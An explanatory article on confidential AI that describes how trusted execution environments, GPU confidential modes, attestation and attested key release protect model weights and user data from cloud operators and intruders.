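# Confidential AI: protecting model weights and data while they are in use

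## What confidential AI protects, and from whom

Confidential AI is the practice of running, training and fine-tuning AI models so that the operator of the computers cannot read the model or the data it works on. Today it relies mostly on processors and graphics chips (GPUs) that can isolate part of a machine's memory from everything else on that machine and sign a statement of which software is running in the isolated part. The general technique is called confidential computing, and it has many applications besides AI.

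Confidential AI exists because ordinary encryption has long protected data at rest (in storage) and in transit (crossing a network), but not data in use, which a chip is working on at that moment. A language model answers a prompt by turning it into numbers and multiplying them with its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a chip cannot ordinarily multiply numbers it cannot read. The computation therefore needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Some methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered them too immature for large language models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes the same gap for business customers, whose data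 is protected on disk and on the network but loses that protection once a model starts to process the prompt.

Suppose a company has trained a model that reads patient records and suggests diagnoses. It runs the model on a GPU server rented from a cloud provider, and a hospital sends its records there. The model and the records are both unencrypted in the server's memory. The cloud provider's hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers, can read the memory of every virtual machine it manages. An administrator with root privileges on the host can read it too, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists this as a danger to both prompts and weights. An intruder who steals an administrator's password gets the same access, so the risk exists even if everyone at the cloud provider is honest.

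### Trusted execution environments, measurement and attestation

The standard definition of confidential computing, from the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), is "the protection of data in use" through computation "in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". The consortium is a Linux Foundation project of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, so the definition comes from the industry that sells the technology. The November 2022 revision added the word "attested". The definition does not mention the cloud and applies equally to a hospital's own server, a phone or a GPU.

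A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of a machine that hardware isolates from the rest. The Consortium requires that outsiders be unable to view the data inside, change that data, or change the code that runs there. Outsiders include other programs on the host, the operating system, the hypervisor, system administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone with physical access to the hardware. The last two requirements concern integrity, which *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) treats as an aim alongside confidentiality. The hospital has reason to care about both, because a host that could not read a record would still be dangerous if it could alter the suggested diagnosis unnoticed.

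Confidential AI relies on hardware because each layer of a computer's software depends on the one beneath it, so a breach in one layer can defeat any protection in the layers above. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a module in the operating system's kernel that keeps processes apart, but that another kernel module could switch off. When the hardware enforces this isolation, the hospital doesn't have to trust the operating system or the hypervisor.

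Isolation alone would not help the hospital much, because the hospital could not tell a real TEE from an imitation remotely. Measurement and attestation let it check. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into the TEE, so it changes if anyone alters either. An attestation is a statement of the measurement, signed by the hardware and sent to a remote party. Before the hospital sends a record, its software sends the server a fresh random challenge. The server's hardware signs the challenge together with the measurement, and the hospital's software checks that the signature is genuine and that the measurement matches the expected program. The company can run the same check before it releases the decryption key for its weights.

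An attestation identifies the program but doesn't establish that the program is safe to use. Software that copied every patient record into a log file would pass if its measurement matched the one the hospital expected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to inspect the code inside the TEE. A hospital that cannot inspect the code has to trust what the model owner says it does.

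Users must still trust the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that has to be sound for the protection to hold. It includes the chip, its firmware, the maker's signing keys and the code inside the TEE. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes the confidential services sold by Microsoft and Google as essentially joint products of hardware vendors and cloud operators, which suggests that confidential AI reduces and shifts the need for trust but does not remove it.

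### Three parties that do not trust one another

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the participants into a model owner (the company in the example), a data owner (the hospital) and a service provider (the cloud provider). The company wants to keep its model's weights and architecture secret from the other two, and the hospital wants the same for its records and the answers it receives. The cloud provider, which has no comparable secret, wants to be able to show the others that it cannot see theirs, because otherwise they may choose another provider.

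Real arrangements often merge two of the roles. In *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for private use of language models, the service provider also owns the model, so there are only two parties. The user must not learn the weights, and the provider must not learn the prompt. Kerner reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells its Model Vault service on the promise that neither Cohere nor the underlying cloud provider can see customers' data. Other cases involve an additional party. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a public agency that scores applications with a model. The agency must keep the weights and scoring rubric from applicants, who could otherwise tailor their applications to the model. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to block even its own access to the weights,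 from the first stage of training onwards.

A system can protect the model without protecting the data, or the reverse. If the cloud provider decrypts the hospital's requests before passing them on, the provider can read the patient records, even though the company's weights may be safe. Anyone who buys a "confidential" service has to check whether it protects the model, the data, or both.

### The assets at each stage

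The secrets change over a model's life:

| Stage | What the model owner wants hidden | What the data owner wants hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Proprietary datasets, training methods, gradients, checkpoints | Records that outside parties contribute, and gradients computed from them |
| Fine-tuning | Weights of the original model, adapted weights | Private records, adapted weights |
| Inference | Weights, architecture, standing instructions to the model | Prompts, retrieved documents, intermediate state, answers |

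Gradients are the corrections that training computes from each batch of examples to adjust the weights. Protecting them matters most in federated training, where, for example, several hospitals keep their records on site and send only gradients to a central server. Because gradients derive from the records, they can carry information about them, and the literature treats gradient confidentiality as a separate goal from protecting inputs and models. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved partway through training. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a checkpoint can represent months of computing, and that training also exposes datasets, new architectures and alignment techniques. They consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security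 priorities. But they found that most current work concerns inference, the stage at which a finished model answers prompts.

Ownership is hardest to settle for fine-tuned weights. If the hospital adapts the company's model to its own patients, the new weights build on the company's investment and contain traces of the hospital's records. In some cases, Pattern Labs and Anthropic count the organisation that fine-tuned the model as the model owner. The hospital would then be both model owner and data owner, even though the model still contains the company's original weights.

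Inference also involves less obvious secrets. While a model processes a patient's file, it produces activations, the intermediate results of each layer, and a key-value cache (KV cache), which stores results for earlier text so that they don't have to be computed again. Both derive from the patient's file, so *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) counts them as data in use, along with prompts and generated text. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) adds the conversation histories and document stores that AI agents keep between tasks, and the passwords they often hold for other services.

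### What the attacker can do

A threat model defines an attacker's powers and the attacks a design must survive. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who completely controls the network, the storage that holds the encrypted weights, and every machine in the system, including the host that runs the TEE. Only the inside of the TEE is out of reach. Each party also treats the other two as attackers. The designer doesn't have to distinguish a hacked cloud provider from a bribed administrator or a dishonest employer, because the design must withstand any of them.

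The Consortium's list of attacks in scope ranges from malicious operating systems and firmware to flaws in the attestation protocol and in the ciphers. It also includes simple physical attacks, such as removing chilled memory modules to read their contents, tapping the connections between chips, or plugging a hostile device into a port. The goal is to make such attacks no longer "economically or logically viable", but the Consortium concedes that a state or a university laboratory may find an attack worthwhile when a thief would not.

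Some systems described as "confidential" assume a weaker threat model than this one. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) presents Talaria, a design that assumes an "honest-but-curious" cloud provider, one that follows the protocol but studies whatever it sees. The paper argues that providers will rarely deviate because they have money and reputation at stake. That may well be true of the provider as a firm, but it does not protect against an intruder who has taken over the provider's systems, a case Talaria excludes. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, an early sketch of the company's own plans, also falls short of the severe model. Because sharing encrypted memory with AI chips was not yet well established, Anthropic would for the time being rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. The weaker assumption about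 the provider could be acceptable to a hospital that fears only inquisitive staff, but not to one that fears a compromised cloud.

Even the severe threat model excludes some attacks. No TEE prevents denial of service, since the cloud provider can always cut the power or the network connection. The Consortium also excludes tampering at the factory and invasive attacks on the chip itself, such as those using electron microscopes. Its guarantee of confidentiality assumes that there are no exploitable side channels, which are indirect signals, such as timing or power use, from which an observer can infer secrets. The Consortium makes chip makers, software suppliers and application developers jointly responsible for ensuring that this assumption holds.

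For AI, the most important threat that TEEs do not cover is leakage through the model's own answers. A customer entitled to use the model can send a great many prompts and work out its parameters from the replies. *SpliTEE* leaves this kind of theft out of scope, and the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), in a submission to the British government, accepts that nobody can fully prevent it. It is slow, whereas copying the server's memory yields the exact weights at once. Answers can also reveal training data. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* cites work by Carlini and others in which researchers extracted training data from deployed models. If the hospital fine-tuned a model on its patients' records and then opened it to outsiders, the model might repeat parts of those records even with every TEE working as designed. Isolation also does not protect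 a model from false or malicious content in its legitimate inputs.

### Access control, contracts and on-device processing

Access control determines which accounts may open which files. The hospital and the company both need it, but the software that enforces it runs on top of the cloud provider's hypervisor. Forough and colleagues observe that a provider with access to the hypervisor can read weights and prompts in unencrypted form, even if the application forbids it.

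Contracts are weak in a different way, because the hospital cannot check that the provider keeps its promises. A provider may promise zero data retention, which means keeping no prompts or answers after it has processed a request, but that promise applies only after its machines have had the prompt in readable form. The Consortium's submission classes contractual controls and certifications as governance assurances, which offer no cryptographic proof of what a running system does. A contract can still oblige the cloud provider to keep the service running, which a TEE cannot do, and the hospital can sue if the provider breaches it.

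On-device processing avoids the cloud provider. If the hospital runs the model on its own computers, the records never leave the building, and that may be all it needs if the model's weights are public. If the model is proprietary, the company has to hand its weights to the hospital, which operates the hardware and could copy them. Confidential computing can help here too. Gekker and colleagues name customers' own premises as one of the places where it would let companies run closed models on hardware they do not own.

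### From processor enclaves to GPUs

The hardware for confidential computing began with ordinary processors. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) became available in autumn 2015 in Skylake chips (Aumasson, *SGX Secure Enclaves In Practice*, 2016). SGX protects an enclave, a walled-off part of a single program. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) describes SGX's aim as integrity and privacy on a computer whose kernel and hypervisor may both be malicious. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX later protected a whole virtual machine, which made it easier to move existing software inside but enlarged the trusted computing base. These protections did little for large AI models while the heavy computation ran on an unprotected GPU. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, traces research on protecting GPUs to a design called Graviton. The first GPU on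 the market to support confidential computing was NVIDIA's H100, which offered the feature to selected users in July 2023 and later made it generally available for single GPUs. The newer Blackwell generation also protects the links between GPUs, so a model too large for one chip can stay protected.

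## How processors and GPUs keep a running model out of the host's reach

The weights of the company's diagnostic model are stored in an encrypted file on the cloud provider's disk. Before a GPU can use them, each block of that file has to travel through the server's main memory, into the processor, across PCIe (the standard connection between a processor and its attached devices) and into the GPU's own memory. Under confidential computing, the provider's host software still manages most of that route, but it moves the block only as ciphertext. The block has to be readable inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU, so the hardware denies the host access to it there.

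### From the disk to private memory

A confidential virtual machine cannot fetch the block by itself, because the disk belongs to the host. Disks, network cards and GPUs normally use direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing main memory without involving the processor's cores. The hypervisor could use this to get round the isolation by telling a disk controller to copy the virtual machine's private pages. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains how the hardware prevents this. The processor keeps a table of who owns each page of memory, and the unit through which devices reach memory checks their accesses against it.

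The virtual machine therefore sets aside some unprotected pages, called a bounce buffer, that the host and its devices can use. *CVM-Store* (2026), which presents a storage design, describes how the device writes incoming data to this buffer and the virtual machine then copies the data into private memory and decrypts it. The host can read the data in the buffer, but only as the same ciphertext that was on the disk. The virtual machine has the decryption key only because it has already passed attestation.

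The virtual machine and the processor cores that run it work with decrypted weights, but the memory chips store them only in encrypted form. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller that encrypts data as it goes to the memory chips and decrypts it as it returns, using a temporary key unique to each virtual machine. A hypervisor that tries to read the virtual machine's memory gets ciphertext or zeros, depending on the make of processor, and a thief who removes the memory module gets ciphertext.

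### What each processor technology isolates

SGX has the smallest trust boundary, which leaves the operating system outside. To read a file, an enclave has to call ordinary host code, as *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers* (2025) describes, and frameworks such as Gramine decrypt the contents as they enter the enclave. TDX and SEV-SNP include the operating system in the boundary. NVIDIA requires a processor with TDX or SEV to protect models on its GPUs, which largely rules out the SGX approach. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, recommend the SNP version of SEV because it guards against attacks on memory integrity.

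AMD's ownership table stops the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's private page or swapping it for another. Intel instead puts a small signed program, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the virtual machine to control the mapping of private memory. In both cases the chip generates the memory encryption keys and never exposes them to the hypervisor.

Amazon's Nitro System isolates workloads with Amazon's own hypervisor and hardware, whereas TDX and SEV-SNP rely on Intel or AMD to keep the cloud provider out. A Nitro Enclave is a sealed virtual machine that runs on processor cores and memory taken from a customer's main virtual machine. It has no disk, network card or login and can communicate only with that machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon built Nitro to exclude its operators entirely, put that guarantee in its service terms and had a third party verify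 it, but they add that outsiders can find such controls difficult to verify. Nitro therefore protects well against a rogue administrator or the customer's own staff, but much less against Amazon itself.

Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from tampering with a page of memory. The attacker might corrupt a block of weights, or might replay a page by putting back an old encrypted copy, which still decrypts correctly. If the old copy holds an earlier patient's record, the model could assess the wrong person. In the first version of SGX, the processor detected both attacks by keeping a tree of counters that covered all enclave memory. The tree limited enclaves to a few hundred megabytes at most, far too little for a large language model, and Intel dropped it from later server chips to allow much larger enclaves.

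TDX and SEV-SNP stop a hypervisor from using software to corrupt or replay memory pages undetected. They protect less against an attacker who can wire a device into the memory bus. TDX can attach a short keyed checksum to memory to detect corruption, but neither TDX nor SEV-SNP keeps the counters needed to detect that a page has been replaced with an older copy, and researchers have exploited this gap. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* states that the hardware detects replay, corruption and remapping, which is too strong a claim when the attacker has access to the memory bus.

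| Technology | What it isolates | Where the memory key is | Tampering and replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | Part of one program | In the processor | The original version detects both, even from a device on the memory bus; later server chips dropped the counters |
| TDX | A whole virtual machine | In the processor, one key per virtual machine | Protects against software attacks; can detect physical corruption but not physical replay |
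| SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | In the AMD chip, one key per virtual machine | Protects against software attacks; detects neither on the memory bus |
| Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from the customer's own | In a server that Amazon designs and runs | Amazon's hypervisor keeps other software out |

A company can now also do without the provider's hypervisor. NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (Sina, 2026). It gives an AI lab a dedicated server that the lab operates and verifies itself, and NVIDIA describes the infrastructure provider as outside the trusted boundary. The provider still houses the machine, so protection against physical attacks matters as much as before.

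### Starting a GPU in confidential mode

The processor's TEE protects only the processor and its private memory, but the block of weights now has to move to the GPU. On an ordinary server, the host can read a GPU's memory and control registers directly over PCIe. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks that access and gives the confidential virtual machine an encrypted connection to the GPU.

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how this works. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest on an H100. They instrumented NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls made by the closed-source software and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. Their account of what happens inside the GPU's firmware is still partly inference.

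An administrator turns on confidential mode by changing a setting stored on the GPU board, and the change takes effect at the next reset. As the GPU boots, a small security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before the firmware runs, so the host cannot substitute firmware that leaks memory. The GPU then activates a firewall on its PCIe side that blocks the host from the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory where the weights will go, and hides most of the control registers.

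To test how much the firewall hides, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and read the whole 16-megabyte register space, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values. Administrators need some registers for routine management, so the readable fields are not in themselves a flaw. But NVIDIA has not documented what they all do, and the researchers urge it to do so.

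Next, the driver inside the virtual machine and a controller on the GPU agree on a shared secret using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices. The host controls the path these messages take but cannot work out the secret from them. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 separate keys from the secret, for different engines, directions of data transfer and levels of software. The GPU accepts programs only after attestation succeeds. When it resets, it deletes the keys and wipes its memory before the host can see that memory again.

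### Across PCIe and into the GPU

The driver encrypts the block of weights a second time, with one of the session keys, and places it in another bounce buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the block, decrypts it and writes it into the protected region. The cipher, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, attaches an authentication tag to every message, so decryption fails if the host changes even one bit. Each end also keeps its own message count, which it feeds into the cipher. If the host resends a recorded message, the counts no longer match and the GPU rejects it. This link therefore detects replay even by someone with a device on the wires, which TDX and SEV-SNP cannot do for main memory.

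Each key should encrypt only a limited amount of data, because the encryption becomes easier to break as an eavesdropper collects more ciphertext. NVIDIA's software can replace keys during a session, but not in every mode. NVIDIA (2025) said in its August release notes that Blackwell GPUs did not yet support key replacement, and that customers using a group of eight Hopper GPUs had to shut down and restart their virtual machines to get new keys.

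Results return by the same route. A copy engine encrypts data before carrying it out of the protected region. The GPU also prevents its arithmetic units from using unprotected memory once they have accessed the protected region, so a faulty or malicious program running on them cannot simply write the weights out to the host.

The sequence of commands a GPU receives can reveal a good deal about a model. The driver sends these commands to the GPU's control processor through an encrypted channel, which adds a small delay to each one. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command and examined the memory that the channel uses. They found that the contents of commands and replies were encrypted, but most of the metadata was not. A hostile host could track the status of calls, and it might reorder, repeat or skip some of them by changing the pointers that mark positions in the queue. The time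 taken by larger transfers also revealed something about their size. None of this exposes weights directly, but Gu and colleagues reported it to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata too.

The host could also infer what a model is doing from the GPU's profiling counters, which record how the GPU spends its time and help programmers speed up their code. NVIDIA's confidential mode disables these counters and a hardware debugging port called JTAG, and it limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that the mode also restricts fine-grained timers. Developers can use the counters in a separate development mode that keeps the encryption running. Attestation fails in that mode, so a company that checks attestation before releasing its weights will not send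 them to such a GPU by mistake.

Copying through bounce buffers is slow, and a newer standard called TDISP makes it unnecessary. The virtual machine verifies the device's identity and firmware, then admits the device to its trust domain. From then on the device can read and write private memory directly, while a companion standard, IDE, encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur list this option for Blackwell GPUs but not for Hopper. The processor and any PCIe switch between it and the device must also support it. In October 2026, *CVM-Store* described TDISP as not yet widely available commercially.

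### Whether GPU memory is itself encrypted

The block has now reached the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU. The H100 stores it there as plaintext, so only access control keeps the host out. NVIDIA considers memory inside the package secure against common physical attack tools. To read the HBM directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. Such attacks are outside the threat model, and Gu and colleagues consider them difficult and very likely to ruin the chip.

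Published accounts conflict on whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100 introduces HBM encryption, but no cloud provider offered that chip in confidential mode at the time, so the claim does not come from a test. *CloakLM* (2026) describes HBM as access-controlled but unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell. It gives the plausible reason that a model rereads its weights on every pass, and encrypting each of those reads would make it prohibitively slow.

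NVIDIA's documents fit *CloakLM*'s account better. Nertney and Mandakolathur refer once to keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but they never list HBM encryption as a Blackwell feature. The August 2025 release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external memory chips, encrypts the traffic to those chips, but they contain no such statement about the B200. The difference makes sense because wiring on a circuit board is much easier to tap than connections inside a package. The company should assume that its weights are in plaintext in a B200's memory until NVIDIA states otherwise.

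It is unclear whether Rubin, the newest generation, encrypts its HBM. NVIDIA lists the links that its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts, and HBM is not on the list. On the product page, NVIDIA says that GPU memory is protected but does not say that it is encrypted.

### From one GPU to the next

A large model does not fit on one GPU, so it is split across several, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. On Hopper, a customer can assign eight GPUs and the four switches that join them to a single virtual machine. In this mode, traffic between the GPUs and the processor stays encrypted, but NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance. No other customer shares the GPUs or switches, so the NVLink data is exposed mainly to someone who can physically tap the connections inside the server.

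Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink, the connection between GPUs. The August 2025 software still allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, but NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now gives a limit of eight for the B200 and B300. Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and NVIDIA says its chips are in full production.

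| Generation | GPU memory | Link to the processor | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Access-controlled, not encrypted | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Access-controlled; no clear statement of encryption from NVIDIA | Encrypted, through bounce buffers, or directly with TDISP where supported | Encrypted, up to eight GPUs |
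| Blackwell (RTX PRO 6000) | Traffic to external memory encrypted | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Not applicable: one GPU per virtual machine in the August 2025 release |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | "Protected"; no clear statement of encryption from NVIDIA | Encrypted, with TDISP and a direct chip-to-chip link | Encrypted, 72 GPUs |

The evidence gets weaker further down the table. Gu and colleagues tested the H100 independently, but the entries for Rubin are based on NVIDIA's own descriptions.

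Data sent beyond NVLink's reach has to cross an ordinary network between servers. Network cards usually read GPU memory directly, through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA, but NVIDIA lists this feature as incompatible with confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell. The data has to go back through the confidential virtual machine, which encrypts it for the network. Rubin systems include ConnectX-9 network cards, which can encrypt traffic between GPUs in hardware. A card that encrypts data also handles the plaintext, so it has to be trustworthy, and NVIDIA includes network cards among the parts that a customer can verify by attestation. The single TEE that NVIDIA describes still covers only one rack.

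### Accelerators with and without their own protection

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for including an AI accelerator in a confidential system. NVIDIA's GPUs follow the first, in which the accelerator itself handles isolation, encryption and attestation. In one variant of this design, only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights, so the processor forwards ciphertext it can't read and needs no TEE. NVIDIA's version needs a TEE on both the processor and the GPU, because the virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU. The company that owns the weights therefore has to trust the virtual machine's whole operating system as well as the GPU's firmware, and a flaw in either could leak the weights.

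The second design attaches an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the processor. The block crosses from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this approach "is not airtight". Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that PCIe analysers, which sit between a device and its socket and record everything that passes, are common in the industry. A technician with one could copy the weights as they load. An accelerator without a confidential mode may also leave its memory and debugging features open, so the designer has to secure them some other way.

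Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two ways to keep the host's software away from such an accelerator. The hardware or hypervisor can reserve the accelerator for the processor cores that belong to the TEE. Or the designer can treat the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE, which means trusting more code. Neither works well if the hypervisor is hostile. If the company attached an ordinary GPU to a virtual machine protected by TDX or SEV-SNP, the GPU could reach only the shared pages. It cannot decrypt anything, so the weights would have to be in those pages as plaintext, where the hypervisor could read them. The second design needs a hypervisor the company trusts, such as Nitro's, and avoiding that trust was much of the reason for using confidential computing.

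Outside NVIDIA's range, there is little evidence that the most commercially important chips natively support confidential computing. Google's TPUs did not yet do so according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1 that was online by April 2026, though Google may have added support since. Amazon's Trainium chips run in servers built on Nitro, which helps protect them against operators, but it is unclear whether the chips can encrypt their own links or prove their own state. AMD's processors can admit an attested GPU to a confidential virtual machine through Trusted I/O, the company's version of TDISP. The GPU must support this too, and the processor feature does not show that AMD's own GPUs do. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI, does list Graphcore's AI chips alongside NVIDIA's as accelerators with TEEs.

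These gaps matter to any developer that uses several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. If a developer puts the same weights on all three, a thief only has to break into the least protected one.

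## How a machine proves what it runs and receives the key to the weights

The company stores its weights encrypted on the cloud provider's disk, so the diagnostic model cannot run until the company supplies the decryption key. The company wants to send that key only to a confidential virtual machine that runs the expected program on genuine hardware. But it cannot inspect the machine directly, and the provider's host software carries every message between them. Attestation gives the company evidence of what the machine is running and on what hardware. The host cannot forge this evidence, and a key release system sends the key only if the evidence is valid.

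### Measuring the software and signing the result

Measured boot records which software a machine loads as it starts. Each program hashes the next one before handing over control: the firmware hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, and so on. The hashes go into registers that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next program)

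H is a hash function such as SHA-384, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. A malicious bootloader cannot remove itself from the record, because the firmware recorded it before it ran and no later entry will bring the register back to the expected value. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe these registers as part of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in many servers. TDX and SEV-SNP also hash the virtual machine's initial memory, so the record does not start with software that the host could have swapped.

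The hardware puts the measurement into a report and signs it. The report also includes the firmware version, a flag for debug mode, and a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with data it chooses. The virtual machine puts the company's random challenge in this field. Without a fresh challenge, the host could save a report from an unmodified machine and present it again after replacing the program.

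The company's software checks the report by following a chain of certificates. The chip's attestation key signed the report, a certificate from the manufacturer authenticates that key, and the manufacturer's root certificate, which the company already holds, authenticates the rest. The software also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any part of the chain. It then confirms that the report contains the challenge it sent and compares the measurement with a list of expected values. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, adds that a policy may also require up-to-date firmware and a specific version of the model.

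The processor's report does not cover the GPU, which has its own identity key, certificates and firmware measurements, so the virtual machine asks the GPU for a second report. NVIDIA runs a service that checks both reports together against its lists of known-good measurements. Two genuine reports could still come from different machines, for example if the host presented one GPU and connected another. NVIDIA relies on the driver inside the virtual machine to prevent this. The processor's report identifies that driver, and the driver requests the GPU's report from the same GPU it shares session keys with.

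A measurement normally covers only what the machine loaded at launch. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by the company Confidential AI, describes the problem this causes with Kubernetes, which starts and stops packaged programs, called containers, across many machines. Two containers on one virtual machine produce the same report, even if one serves the diagnostic model and the other copies files. A key broker that checked only the launch measurement would give both the key. The company's solution ties each report to the identity of the running program, including its start-up options, because the same program may behave differently with different options. NVIDIA instead puts each group of containers in its own small confidential virtual machine and checks the runtime policy along with the hardware.

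Attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to later prompts. But if an attacker exploits a bug in the model server an hour after launch, the measurement stays the same, and the company has no sign that anything has changed.

### Releasing the key, step by step

Key release normally uses two layers of encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key. The key management service (KMS) then processes only a few dozen bytes instead of a terabyte of weights, and the company can replace the wrapping key without encrypting the weights again.

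Suppose the company runs the KMS on a machine of its own. The exchange, based on the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic with a challenge added, goes as follows:

1. The company generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it. The KMS encrypts the data key under its wrapping key. The company uploads the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key to the cloud provider, and the wrapping key stays in the KMS.
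2. The virtual machine starts, and the hardware measures its software. The machine copies both files from the disk but can decrypt neither.
3. The virtual machine contacts the KMS, which replies with a random challenge.
4. The virtual machine creates a one-time pair of keys, one public and one private. It hashes the challenge together with the public key, puts the result in the free field of the processor's report and obtains the signed reports.
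5. The virtual machine sends the KMS the reports, the public key and the wrapped data key.
6. The KMS checks the signatures, certificates and measurements. It also recomputes the hash of the challenge and the public key, to confirm that this public key belongs to this virtual machine.
7. The KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the one-time public key and sends it back.
8. The virtual machine opens the message with its private key, decrypts the weights in private memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

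The hash in step 4 stops the host from stealing the data key in transit. The host relays the message in step 5, so it could replace the public key with its own to make the KMS encrypt the data key to the host. But it cannot change the signed hash to match, so the substitution would fail at step 6. The host can record the reply in step 7 but cannot decrypt it, because the private key exists only inside the virtual machine.

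Bartock and colleagues built a working version of such an exchange, in which a virtual machine protected by TDX ran an encrypted model on sample health data. The virtual machine sends its report to Intel Trust Authority, an attestation service, and receives a signed token. It presents the token to a key broker, which applies a release policy and then asks the KMS for the key. The KMS applies its own policy as well, which makes a mistake in either one less dangerous. But Intel makes the processor, certifies its keys, runs the attestation service, supplies the key broker and employs one of the draft's three authors. A company that wanted to rely less on Intel could verify the reports itself, though it would still depend on Intel's certificates.

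The prototype shows that the protocol works, but it is not an example of secure deployment. It uses a small virtual machine without a GPU, and its settings files contain the key broker's administrator password in plain text, a shortcut the draft warns against.

The hospital runs its own check before it sends any records. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) calls this arrangement mutual attestation.

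### Where the key management service sits

Attestation protects the weights only if there is no other way to obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS, which differ mainly in who else could access it.

| Location of the KMS | Thief with the company's cloud administrator account | The cloud provider itself | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Can edit the policy and decrypt the weights | Could bypass the policy | Anyone who may edit the policy can obtain the weights |
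| The company's own machine | Gets only ciphertext | Gets only ciphertext | The company has to build and defend the KMS itself |
| Inside the TEE | Gets only ciphertext | Gets only ciphertext unless it breaks the TEE | A restart can destroy the key |

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient option, because some of these services can already check attestations. But a thief who steals the password of the company's administrator account at Amazon could get the weights without attacking the TEE. The thief finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which key protects them and adds a line to the key's policy that lets the stolen account decrypt them. The provider could also bypass the policy, so a company that chooses this option must still trust the provider it wanted to exclude.

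Running the KMS on the company's own machine keeps the policy out of the thief's reach. But the company then has to secure a connection across the internet, protect the wrapping key and write software that checks attestations correctly. Mistakes in that software are easy to make. If the KMS failed to verify a signature or accepted a virtual machine in debug mode, an attacker could obtain the key with a malicious image. Staff who administer the KMS could also misuse it.

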